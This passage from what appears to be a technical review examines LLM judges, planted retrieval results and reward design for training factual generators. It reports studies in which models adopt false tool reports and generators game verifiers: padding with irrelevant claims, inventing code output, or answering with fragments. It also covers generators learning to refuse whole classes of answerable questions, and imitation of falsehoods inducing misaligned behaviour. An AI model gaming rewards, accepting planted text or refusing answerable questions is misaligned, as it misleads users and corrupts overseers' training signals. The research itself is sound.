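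A generator may cite a good page that the judge's search missed, so the judge shouldn't ignore citations completely. It can reasonably open the cited page, count it as one source at most, and pass the answer only if a source the generator didn't choose also supports it. This rule will fail some true answers that rest on a single obscure document. If those answers matter, the judge can withhold its verdict instead.

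### Reassuring reports need the most checking

Judges may also receive reports from other tools, such as a citation checker that marks a source as verified. Models rely on such reports too readily. In Yang and colleagues' main experiment, 14 models adopted plausible false search results 68.0% of the time. On questions they had answered correctly without a tool, the rate was still 56.4%. Four stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, abandoned correct answers 33% to 40% of the time on a smaller set of questions. Some models mentioned the conflict in their reasoning but still gave the false answer, usually without warning the user.

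A report can also be true but irrelevant. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case in which the locations of events made the evidence physically impossible. Gemini 3 Flash used a verification tool that checked only the timestamps, and treated its positive result as conclusive. A tool's output should therefore state exactly what the tool checked.

Whether models check a report depends on what it claims. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested models that looked for security flaws in computer code with the help of notes from an analysis program. Some notes falsely assured the model that a necessary safety check was present, and others falsely warned that one was missing. Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven model configurations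 and sometimes raised it, because the model looked for the check and found it.

The difference seems to come mainly from whether the model checks the claim. DeepSeek's non-reasoning model disputed 80% of false alarms during its reviews but only 28% of false assurances. When asked directly to verify each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances.

Instructions did not reliably fix the problem. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points on the first set of code, but on new code the gain was about 8 points and not statistically significant. It worked better to add a separate call that checked each note and listed the ones the code contradicted. On 300 unseen pairs of functions, this raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 54% to 66% when the assurances were false, without reducing its accuracy when the notes were true. A second model,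 Qwen-plus, gained 6 points, which could have been chance. The method also doubles the number of calls.

Factual answers are harder to judge than code, because the text in front of the judge may not settle the claim the way code often does. But if judges of factual answers share this tendency, a false "verified" will do more damage than a false "unsupported", because it will lead them to accept wrong answers. A designer who can't check every report should check the "verified" ones.

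The judge's own notes need similar care. A system may save an unchecked conclusion and retrieve it days later, formatted as a database record. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested part of this problem by asking Claude Opus 5 for codes that it could know only from the conversation. The model adopted a false code from a tool result in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the test. It never did so when the code appeared only in one of its own earlier messages. Marking the record "unchecked" didn't help, as the model still adopted the false code in 15 of 24 trials.

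The tool format wasn't essential, though. When the prompt mentioned both records in advance, Claude adopted false codes from plain text in 60 of 60 trials and from tool results in 57 of 60. In a separate run with a reliable checking tool, it used the tool in all 144 conversations and adopted none of the 96 false codes. These results come from one model on an artificial task with a checker that was always right, but they suggest that a judge should never count a saved verdict as a new source, and that access to an independent check protects it better than a warning label.

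### When memory helps

Unlike retrieved pages, the judge's memory can't be altered after training, so it is a useful check on well-known facts that don't change, provided the false claim wasn't already common in the training data. All 14 models that Yang and colleagues tested could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II, a monkey, when given altered search results. A judge that is sure of such a fact should treat contradicting pages as suspect, however many there are.

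A judge's memory is a poor defence against planted text on subjects it knows little about. For this reason, Tan and colleagues criticise defences that use a model's knowledge to filter out such text. In Xiang and colleagues' main tests, the two small models answered only 8% and 2% of short-answer questions about recent news correctly without documents, so they had almost nothing to check a page against.

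As in ClashEval, a model that relies more on its memory rejects more true pages as well as more false ones. When Yang and colleagues told six models to compare search results with what they already knew, adoption of false results fell from 75.4% to 67.6%, but accuracy with true results also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%. Even if every false answer avoided became a correct one, the instruction would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 30% of the results were false. Telling the models to verify conflicts with further tool use lowered adoption of false results only to 70.0%, but left accuracy with true results unchanged.

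When the question is who heads a company, rejecting the page's claim may only preserve an outdated belief, since the judge remembers Alvarez whether the page is true or planted. The disagreement is a reason to look for a source that outsiders can't easily add to or edit, such as the company's official filings, and to withhold the verdict if there isn't one.

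## Turn the verdict into a reward without teaching the judge's errors

Rewarding an accepted answer with 1 and a rejected one with 0, as in the earlier examples, encourages guessing, because a wrong guess scores no lower than an admission of ignorance. Designers therefore often let the generator decline, for instance by writing "I don't know", and give it a reward *a* between 0 and 1 for doing so. The judge's errors then affect when declining is the better choice for the generator.

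### When answering pays

Suppose the generator's answer is right with probability *p*, and the judge has false acceptance rate *A* and false rejection rate *R*. The expected reward for answering is:

*p*(1 − *R*) + (1 − *p*)*A* = *A* + *p*(1 − *A* − *R*)

Answering pays when this exceeds *a*. If *A* + *R* is below 1, the condition becomes:

*p* > (*a* − *A*)/(1 − *A* − *R*)

With a perfect judge and *a* = 0.5, the generator should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. Some designers instead give a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the same scheme on a different scale, and *TIAR* (2026) derives the same threshold of 0.5 for it.

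If the judge passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 30% of right ones, the threshold rises to 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. The generator then gets more reward by declining questions it would get right 60% of the time, so training makes it too cautious. If the judge passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones, the threshold drops to 0.33, and training rewards guesses that are probably wrong.

A judge might have the stricter pair of rates if it requires support from both its memory and the evidence, or if it fails any answer its search can't confirm. It might have the more lenient pair if it accepts an answer supported by either one, or if it passes any answer its search doesn't contradict. The effect can be extreme on obscure topics. Here are the thresholds at *a* = 0.5 for the three rules on silent searches, using the same invented error rates as before.

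| Rule | Well-documented matters | Obscure matters |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported means wrong | 0.53 | Never answer |
| Only contradiction means wrong | 0.34 | Always answer |
| Fall back on memory | 0.47 | 0.41 |

In general, answering never pays once *R* reaches 1 − *a*, and it always pays once *A* reaches *a*.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) provides data for checking the formula. They trained two generators, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer short factual questions from memory or decline, with *a* = 0.5. One judge, Qwen3.5-9B, gave each answer a probability of being correct. They made the judge stricter by raising the probability an answer needed to pass. The table shows the Qwen generator's results on new questions from PopQA, with the thresholds calculated from the judge's measured error rates.

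| Grader | *A* | *R* | Calculated threshold | Declined | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key, treated as perfect | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 38% | 10% |
| Judge, default setting | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 7% | 31% |
| Judge, stricter | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 42% | 9% |
| Judge, strictest | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 63% | 2% |

The generator declined more often as the threshold rose, as the formula predicts, but the formula is a poor guide to exactly how much more often. In Yue and Vance's data, an expected-reward rule with no fitted constants did not explain the differences between judges.

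A designer who knows the error rates could try to correct the threshold by changing *a*. A threshold of *t* requires *a* = *A* + *t*(1 − *A* − *R*). For a threshold of 0.5, *a* is 0.4 for the strict judge in the first example and 0.6 for the lenient one. But error rates vary with the subject. Under "unsupported means wrong", the right value of *a* is 0.475 for well-documented matters and 0.11 for obscure ones.

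GRPO can also cancel the adjustment. If a group contains two declined answers and six rejected ones, the declined answers get an advantage of +1.73 whether *a* is 0.1 or 0.9, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Yue and Vance left out that division when they tested *a* = 0.85 with lenient judges. In three of four combinations, the generator still declined much less often than one trained on the answer key with the same reward, although the formula predicts more declining than with the key for the default judge in the table. The generator probably declined less because the judge's false acceptances fall on particular questions, where the generator can learn the accepted wrong answer and earn 1 every time.

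### Random errors mostly slow learning

The threshold formula assumes that a judge's errors are random, meaning that their probability depends only on whether the answer is right. A right answer then gets an average reward of 1 − *R*, and a wrong one gets *A*. The generator learns from the difference, 1 − *A* − *R*.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies for GRPO. If *w* is the share of the generator's answers to a question that are wrong, it changes over training time *t* as follows:

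*dw/dt* = −*η* × (1 − *A* − *R*)/*σ* × *w*²(1 − *w*)²

Here *η* is the learning rate and *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. If 1 − *A* − *R* is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear. If it is zero, nothing changes on average, and if it is negative, right answers disappear. The size of 1 − *A* − *R* affects only the speed. With *A* = 0.1, *R* = 0.3 and half the answers wrong, the generator learns at about 61% of the speed it would with a perfect judge.

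The delay grows towards the end of training. With a perfect judge, *w* eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of training time, so cutting it to a tenth takes about three times as long. If the judge makes any false rejections, *w* falls only in inverse proportion to training time, and the same cut takes ten times as long. A generator that would eventually reach a low *w* may therefore still be behind when the training budget runs out.

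Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs while randomly corrupting the test results. The model's accuracy rose when 1 − *A* − *R* was positive and fell when it was negative. Gupta and Joshi report that in other studies, false acceptances did somewhat more damage than false rejections at the same value of 1 − *A* − *R*. They also cite a study with a fixed amount of training in which random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

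Which errors occur together also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on 374 programming problems with three tests each. They arranged each problem's results in a grid, with one row per program and one column per test, and reversed the results in randomly chosen parts of it, at rates of up to 50%. The table shows Qwen3 8B's final score when each part had a 10% chance of being reversed.

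| What they reversed | Final score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 |
| The whole grid | 0.883 |
| One test's results for every program | 0.881 |
| Every test result for one program | 0.863 |
| Individual test results | 0.852 |

Reversing the whole grid does little harm because it flips the sign of every advantage in the group without changing its size. If this happens with probability *q*, the average advantage is still 1 − 2*q* times the correct one. Reversing results for only some programs, however, scrambles their ranking.

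With whole-grid reversals, the average score late in training was within one point of the score from training without errors at rates up to 20%, about two points lower at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%. These figures are imprecise because there were only 90 test problems. At a rate of 20%, the 95% interval ran from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. Most of the other settings had one or two training runs. A small check on multiple-choice science questions, with one run at each rate, found no visible loss at 5% or 30%.

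The title's claim needs a larger qualification when the judge has false beliefs. Plesner and colleagues redrew the errors each time the generator returned to a problem, so correct verdicts on later visits were likely to outweigh a wrong one. They state that their experiments "do not model persistent verifier blind spots". When they used real models as judges, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.900 with the actual tests. The smaller judge's rewards kept rising while the true score fell.

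### Systematic errors teach a habit

A generator can learn to trigger a judge's systematic error or to avoid it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, giving a perfect checker one fault at a time.

When the checker rejected right answers that used a common formatting mark, the generator dropped the mark and ended up almost as accurate as normal. When the checker rejected everything in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese. False rejections mostly delayed learning, as long as the generator had another way to give the right answer. If a checker rejected every answer in a subject, the generator would have nothing to learn from in that subject.

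False acceptances were worse. When the checker passed any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a faultless checker. The generator could write "Certainly" and still do the sum correctly, but "python" led it to write code and invent the output.

Measuring a judge's error rate before training is not enough, because the number of errors at the start didn't predict how much the generator suffered. A checker that accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the true value made the generator's performance level off early. A checker that accepted them on only one side made fewer mistakes at first but produced a worse generator.

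Gupta and Joshi use the same distinction to reconcile studies that seem to disagree. In one, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, close to the 75.9% it scored with correct rewards. Another study found wrong labels destructive, but it took them from the model's own wrong answers. These lowered the score by 1.5 points when they made up 10% of the labels and by 9.8 points when they made up all of them. An outdated judge's errors resemble those labels if the generator learned the same outdated facts, because the judge then rewards wrong answers that the generator already tends to give.

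### A judge with an outdated belief

The hypothetical judge from the discussion of search is right about 92% of the time overall but always wrong on 50 outdated questions out of 1,000. If its errors on the other questions are balanced, its average 1 − *A* − *R* is 0.84, which seems to imply slightly slower learning.

But the generator learns its answer to each question from the verdicts on that question. On the 50 outdated questions, the judge always accepts "Alvarez" and rejects "Baker", so *A* and *R* are both 1 and the factor is −1. Training then moves the generator towards the false answer about as fast as training with a perfect judge would move it towards the true one. A judge that trusts every document has the same factor on questions where the retrieved page is planted.

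Letting the generator decline doesn't prevent this. Suppose it answers Baker six times, Alvarez once and "I don't know" once, with *a* = 0.5. The advantages are −0.54 for each Baker, +2.33 for Alvarez and +0.90 for declining, so training reinforces both the false answer and the refusal. If the generator instead answers Baker seven times and declines once, training reinforces only declining. A generator with newer knowledge than its judge would then learn to decline instead of giving the correct answer.

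An occasional correct verdict wouldn't help much either. If a trusted judge graded a share *s* of the groups on such a question, the average factor would be *s* − (1 − *s*), or 2*s* − 1, which is positive only when *s* is above one half. Egashira and colleagues got good results on some faults by using a perfect checker at every tenth step, but practice on any sum improves a model's arithmetic, whereas a correct verdict about one company doesn't teach the model who runs another.

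No published experiment appears to have trained a generator on a judge with deliberately outdated beliefs. Yue and Vance come closest. They did 814 training runs on factual questions, using several judges that were sometimes wrong, and found that false acceptances and false rejections spread very differently.

When the grader accepted a wrong answer, the effect was mostly limited to that question. In a controlled test, a grader accepted a fixed set of wrong answers. Among wrong answers that the untrained model had given in 2 to 7 of 32 attempts, those the grader rewarded became the model's final answer 26% of the time for Qwen and 21% for Llama, compared with 0.5% for those it didn't reward. On new questions, the rewarded wrong answers were no more common than the others. The generators had learned particular falsehoods, mainly through repeated training on the same questions, rather than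 a general tendency to give false answers.

When the judge wrongly rejected answers to a recognisable kind of question, Llama learned to refuse other questions of that kind. Among the 750 training questions from PopQA, Llama correctly answered twelve about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. The strictest version of the Qwen judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals outside the training set that it had known before, but only about 1% of present-day capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name.

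They then changed only the verdicts on those twelve answers, using a grader that copied another strict judge on everything else.

| Right answers rejected, out of 12 | Former-state capitals Llama refused | Former-state capitals Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Even with a grader that accepted as many answers overall as the answer key did, rejecting all twelve raised Llama's refusals from 5% to 90%. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges rejected the same answers. The loss didn't show up in overall accuracy or refusal rates either, because these generators refused about as many answers as generators trained with random rejections, though different ones.

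These judges erred mostly by being too strict rather than by being misinformed. The Qwen judge gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being right as the capital of the Roman Republic, but at its strictest setting an answer needed more than 0.98 to pass. It is therefore a guess, though a reasonable one, that an outdated judge would have a similar effect. If the judge rejected the new names for a dozen posts that had recently changed hands, the generator might start declining questions about office-holders in general, because it can't tell from the question which posts have changed.

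Yue and Vance recommend checking for this before training. The designer runs the judge on answers that the untrained generator gives consistently, and counts the rejections for each kind of question. The generator will probably stop answering the kinds that the judge mostly rejects. They also tried replacing the judge with a rule that rewarded the generator for the answer that at least 20 of its 32 untrained attempts agreed on, or for declining if there was no such answer. On average, the rule did as well as the answer key at teaching when to decline, but it failed for one overconfident model until they made it stricter. It wouldn't correct an outdated belief, because it would reward a generator that always answers "Alvarez" for that answer.

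When the generator knows better than the judge, training it on the judge's errors may also make it misaligned on unrelated questions. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate harmless but false statements, then asked them unrelated questions designed to reveal harmful or deceptive behaviour. When they trained models on answers to mathematics problems, the share of misaligned replies rose from 4% to over 60% as the answers became more obviously wrong. In another test, they changed one recent news fact at a time. The more strongly a model still represented the true fact after training, the more misaligned its replies were.

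This was imitation of prepared text, a blunter method than rewarding some of a generator's own answers, so it is unclear whether a judge's errors would have the same effect. The concern also applies when the judge is right, because, as Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out, a true update also contradicts what a model has already learned. A generator that learned to answer "Baker" only because the judge rewarded it, while its weights still favoured Alvarez, might have a similar problem.

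### How far mathematics and code are a guide to facts

Most of the evidence on noisy rewards comes from mathematics and programming. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Some of those results may be due less to the training than to models having already seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a popular mathematics test after training with random rewards, and when given 60% of each problem's text, it could reproduce the rest for more than half of the problems.

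The direction of learning under random errors should carry over from mathematics to facts, since the derivation doesn't depend on the subject. Tolerance for persistent errors is less likely to carry over. In mathematics, correct rewards on most questions can teach a method that also works on the questions with wrong rewards. Facts have to be learned one at a time, so a judge that is permanently wrong about 5% of them can teach the generator falsehoods about that 5% while it improves on the rest. Learning facts separately also limits the damage, as Yue and Vance's results on false acceptances suggest.

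Rewards also can't supply a fact that the generator never produces. In Rad and colleagues' equation, *w* doesn't move if it starts at exactly 1. A model can sometimes find the solution to a sum by trying different steps, but if its training ended before March and it can't search, it is unlikely ever to write "Baker". Even a perfect judge could then only teach it to decline. In Yue and Vance's experiments, training with graders that knew the answers corrected only about one more answer per hundred new questions than training on the generator's own majority answers.

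Errors that depend on the form of an answer probably carry over most readily to new questions, because a generator can use the same form on any question. When a grader in Yue and Vance's experiments rewarded long wrong answers, the generators gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A factual judge that overrates citations or confident phrasing would presumably have effects like those of Egashira and colleagues' "Certainly".

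### What to pay when the judge withholds its verdict

A withheld verdict must also be given a reward or left out by rule. Suppose the judge accepts three answers in a group of eight, rejects three and withholds its verdict on two. The table gives the advantages under four policies for handling the withheld verdicts.

| Policy for withheld verdicts | Accepted | Rejected | Withheld | What the generator learns |
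|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay zero | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | To avoid claims the judge can't settle, including true ones |
| Pay 1 | +0.77 | −1.29 | +0.77 | To make claims the judge can't settle |
| Pay the average of the settled answers | +1.15 | −1.15 | 0 | Nothing directly from the withheld answers |
| Drop the question | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing from any of the eight answers |

A reward of zero treats "not enough evidence" as "refuted", and a reward of 1 treats it as "supported". Zero can also reinforce an outdated belief. If a judge passes two Alvarez answers from memory but withholds its verdict on six Baker answers because its memory and the page disagree, giving those six a zero trains the generator towards Alvarez. The other three policies give no signal in that case, which is better.

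The reward for a withheld verdict should also fit with *a*, the reward for declining. Suppose the judge withholds on a share *W* of answers, equally often for right and wrong ones, and pays *b* for them. Answering then pays when:

(1 − *W*)[*A* + *p*(1 − *A* − *R*)] + *Wb* > *a*

If *b* = *a*, *W* cancels out and the threshold is the same as before, however often the judge withholds. Otherwise the threshold can move a long way. Suppose *a* = 0.5 and the judge withholds on 60% of answers and is never wrong on the rest. The threshold is then 0.5 when *b* = 0.5, but declining always has the higher expected reward when *b* = 0, and answering always does when *b* = 1. Giving a withheld answer the same reward as a declined one is therefore a sensible default when the generator can decline. It isn't perfectly neutral, because in a group of mostly rejected answers a withheld answer still scores above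 the group's average, as a declined one does.

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards for unsettled answers in mathematics. The system took the most common of eight answers and tried to prove it correct with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. If the proof succeeded, solutions with that answer earned 1 and the rest earned 0. The table shows the average score across nine tests under each policy for handling failed proofs.

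| Policy when the proof fails | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone zero | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Reward an answer chosen at random | 30.1 | 27.8 | 37.0 |
| Reward the most common answer | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| ResZero | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| *For comparison: known correct answers* | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

Giving every answer zero reward did fairly well. It provides no signal, so it amounts to dropping the question. Rewarding the majority answer when it was unproved did badly for both Qwen models, which scored zero on two sets of competition problems. This is a reason not to treat an unsettled answer as correct just because the generator gives it often.

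ResZero, the researchers' own method, did best. It slightly penalises the most common answer and rewards the others according to how much they agree among themselves, which would be risky for factual questions. If the generator answers Baker six times and Alvarez twice, and the judge can't tell which is right, ResZero gives each Alvarez answer 0.0056 and each Baker answer −0.0019. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which turns these rewards into advantages of about +1.73 and −0.58, the same as if the judge had accepted Alvarez and rejected Baker. A search that finds nothing about a small family firm is hardly a reason to doubt the generator's most common answer, even if a failed proof may be a reason to doubt a mathematical one.

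Every neutral policy leaves some questions untrained, mostly those about obscure subjects, recent changes and matters on which sources disagree. The generator is also most likely to be wrong on these questions. When the judge has settled only some of the answers to a question, it is usually better to keep those verdicts and neutralise the rest than to drop the whole question and lose them. Training can still indirectly change how the generator responds to questions without any verdict. Yue and Vance's results suggest that if the judge rejects the few answers about small firms that it does settle, the generator will start declining to answer other questions about small firms too.

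## Compare what generators learned under different reward policies

Several groups have trained generators on verdicts that a model reached using retrieved evidence, so some of these predictions can be checked. Most of the experiments used long answers, such as biographies, which can contain dozens of claims. In such answers, the judge's rule influences which claims the generator includes, how relevant they are to the question, and whether it answers at all.

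### Unsupported counts as wrong

VeriScore automatically scores long answers. A language model extracts the checkable claims from an answer, the system runs a web search for each one, and a model decides whether the results support it. A true claim that the search fails to confirm gets the same label as a false one.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, built a reward on this method. If *F* is the number of supported claims and *T* the total number, the reward is:

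*F*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μV*

*V* is 1 if a language model prefers the answer over one from the original, untrained generator, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The first term is precision, the share of claims that are supported, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Precision alone could teach the generator to state only a few safe facts, so the second term rewards the number of supported claims. Its logarithm makes each extra claim worth less than the one before. The third term is included because a generator can make many true statements that don't answer the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version said he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

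The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 questions with different versions of the reward. The table shows averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained generator's answer over the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
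| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (*λ* = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (*μ* = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (*λ* = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (*λ* = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Without the relevance term, the generator's answers were worst when its precision and detail scores were highest. The researchers found that general statements with little bearing on the question had inflated both scores in these answers. The main version of their method therefore uses precision and relevance and sets *λ* to zero.

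Rewarding precision alone didn't shorten the answers here, probably because of the extra 1 in the denominator. An answer with one supported claim and no others scores 0.5, while one with ten claims, all supported, scores 0.91. Other precision rewards do seem to make answers less detailed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, report that rewards based on FActScore, an older method than VeriScore, consistently raised precision but reduced coverage. To counter this, they sampled eight answers from the original model, collected the claims that Wikipedia supported, and rewarded the generator for including them.

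The formula also shows which claims are worth adding. If the search has probability *q* of confirming a new claim, adding it raises the expected first term when:

(*F* + *q*)/(*T* + 2) > *F*/(*T* + 1), which simplifies to *q* > *F*/(*T* + 1)

An answer with 29 supported claims out of 40 scores 0.71, so adding another claim raises the expected score only if the search has more than a 71% chance of confirming it. Under the invented rates from the discussion of silent searches, the search confirms only 20% of true claims about obscure matters, so adding even an obscure fact the generator is certain of would lower its expected score, while adding a remark about immigration law would raise it.

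### Only contradiction counts

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tested the opposite rule with a reward called Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward). It works like this:

1. Take real requests from a collection of chatbot conversations, and keep those whose answers contain checkable facts.
2. Search Google using the answer that the collection already contains, and store up to ten pages. Drop any request with fewer than three pages.
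3. During training, retrieve the eight stored passages most relevant to the generator's answer.
4. Show the request, the answer and the passages to a judge, Qwen3-32B. The answer gets 0 if anything in it contradicts the passages, and 1 otherwise.

Under the judge's instructions, leaving information out is not an error. Step 2 also keeps training away from the subjects where this rule is most lenient, because obscure requests are less likely to have three pages.

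To compare the two rules, suppose the generator writes a profile of the company with eight claims that the evidence supports, and must choose whether to add a sentence naming Baker as the company's head.

| Profile | Share of supported claims, *F*/(*T* + 1) | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mention the head | 0.89 | 1 |
| Names Baker, and a page confirms it | 0.90 | 1 |
| Names Baker, and no page mentions the head | 0.80 | 1 |
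| Names Baker, and an old page names Alvarez | 0.80 | 0 |

Under Binary RAR, an extra sentence cannot raise the reward, but it can reduce it to zero if it contradicts an outdated stored page. Longer answers are riskier because they contain more claims that could contradict the documents. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of doing so, an answer with 30 claims passes 21% of the time and one with 14 passes 49%.

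The rule also gives "I don't know" the full reward of 1, so answering can never have a higher expected reward than declining. Only a penalty for moving away from the original model, weighted by a number *β*, stops the generator from declining every question. If training reached its theoretical optimum, each answer's new probability would be proportional to its old probability times *e*^(reward/*β*). With *β* = 0.001, wrong answers would practically disappear, while correct answers and "I don't know" would keep their relative frequencies. If the original model answered a question correctly 60% of the time, answered wrongly 38% of the time and declined 2% of the time, the trained model would answer correctly 97% of the time and decline 3% of the time. If the original rates were 2% correct, 90% wrong and 8% declined, the trained model would decline 80% of the time. The generator would thus mostly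 decline the questions it tended to get wrong.

Actual training stops short of that optimum, but the results for Qwen3-8B fit the pattern. The next table compares three rewards by the share of false claims in long answers, the share of short questions answered wrongly, and the score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares the general quality of answers.

| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
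|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |
| General quality score | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |

Training with Binary RAR reduced the average number of claims in biographies from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only from 8.8 to 8.6. The number of false claims therefore fell by about three quarters. On PopQA, the trained generator declined to answer 55.2% of the questions. Its wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of all questions, and its right answers only from about 20% to 18%. When the prompt required a guess, it was as accurate as before training, so it had not lost the ability to answer. The evaluation of long answers counted unsupported claims as false, which is stricter than the rule used in training, so a lenient measure doesn't explain the improvement there.

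The comparison with VeriScore may be less fair. The description of that baseline includes no relevance term, and its loss of general quality resembles what Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw when they omitted the term. The experimenters also stopped training if scores on any of ten general benchmarks fell by more than 10%, so Binary RAR's preserved scores partly reflect that stopping rule.

Binary RAR also failed when *β* was 0.001, because the generator learned to write very short, uninformative answers, which rarely contradict anything. Raising *β* to 0.003 prevented this. But the paper also lists 0.001 for the successful Qwen3-8B run, so the safe value probably depends on the model and has to be found by trial.

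When the researchers rewarded the share of claims that nothing contradicted, the generator added true statements that were less relevant to the request, much as it did under VeriScore. Such padding doesn't increase the reward under the all-or-nothing rule, because an answer with no contradictions already gets the maximum. Asking the same judge for a rating from 0 to 10 also didn't work well, because the generator learned which styles the judge preferred.

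### A general quality score

The last row of that table shows results for a judge that rated only overall quality, from 0 to 10. Training on its ratings raised the share of false claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers by 3.5 percentage points. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, the share rose from 66.2% to 68.1%. Both models gave slightly fewer wrong short answers.

The increases in false claims may have occurred because the judge mostly rewarded thorough elaboration. In one example, it correctly gave a lower score to an answer with a factual error, but correcting the error raised the score by only 0.1. A generator that adds details it doesn't know to be true will score well with such a judge. The increases are small and come from one research group, so they are better evidence that a general score fails to reduce false claims than that it reliably adds them.

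### Do the gains hold up?

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compares five methods by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each and running the same tests. FactGRPO, as the paper calls it, uses the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. FLAME and FactAlign train on stored answers that an automatic checker has ranked or labelled by how well evidence supports their claims. KnowRL and FAITH use short questions with known answers and give some credit for declining to answer. The comparison does not include Binary RAR.

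The table shows some of the results. SimpleQA is a set of difficult short questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Generator | SimpleQA: right | SimpleQA: declined | TruthfulQA: right | Claims per biography | Precision in biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.4% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 27.6 | 35.1% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 85.1% | 42.4% | 23.5 | 33.8% |
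| FactAlign | 3.2% | 81.3% | 43.5% | 27.1 | 34.3% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 82.2% | 40.3% | 29.8 | 28.1% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 41.4% | 23.1% | 25.4 | 34.2% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 0% | 17.0% | 0.6 | 37.4% |

No method improved substantially on the original. FactGRPO had one small but statistically significant gain in biographies, of 0.017 on a 0-to-1 scale, after the researchers removed irrelevant claims. FAITH had the highest precision because it answered biography requests with a word or two.

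The researchers attribute these failures to rewards that favour length, format or brevity over accuracy. They have good evidence that poor answers can earn high rewards. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, one FactGRPO generator produced a statement that it had no information about him, followed by a description of what garden designers do. That answer scored 0.93 for factuality and zero for relevance. It came from a run without the relevance term, but adding the term made no measurable difference. FAITH's reward model accepts any answer that the reference contains, so a fragment can earn full marks. FLAME's reward ranked the original model's answers above those of the generator it had helped to train.

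The evidence that the rewards taught these habits is weaker. Every method except FactAlign trained the generator on example answers before applying its reward. After that stage alone, FactGRPO's accuracy on TruthfulQA was already 23.6%, and FAITH's biographies had shrunk from 274 words to three. The rewards then changed accuracy on the short questions by at most 0.7 points. Supported but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, at the low end of the range for generators that wrote at length. The reward favors such padding, but these runs don't show that the generator learned to produce more of it.

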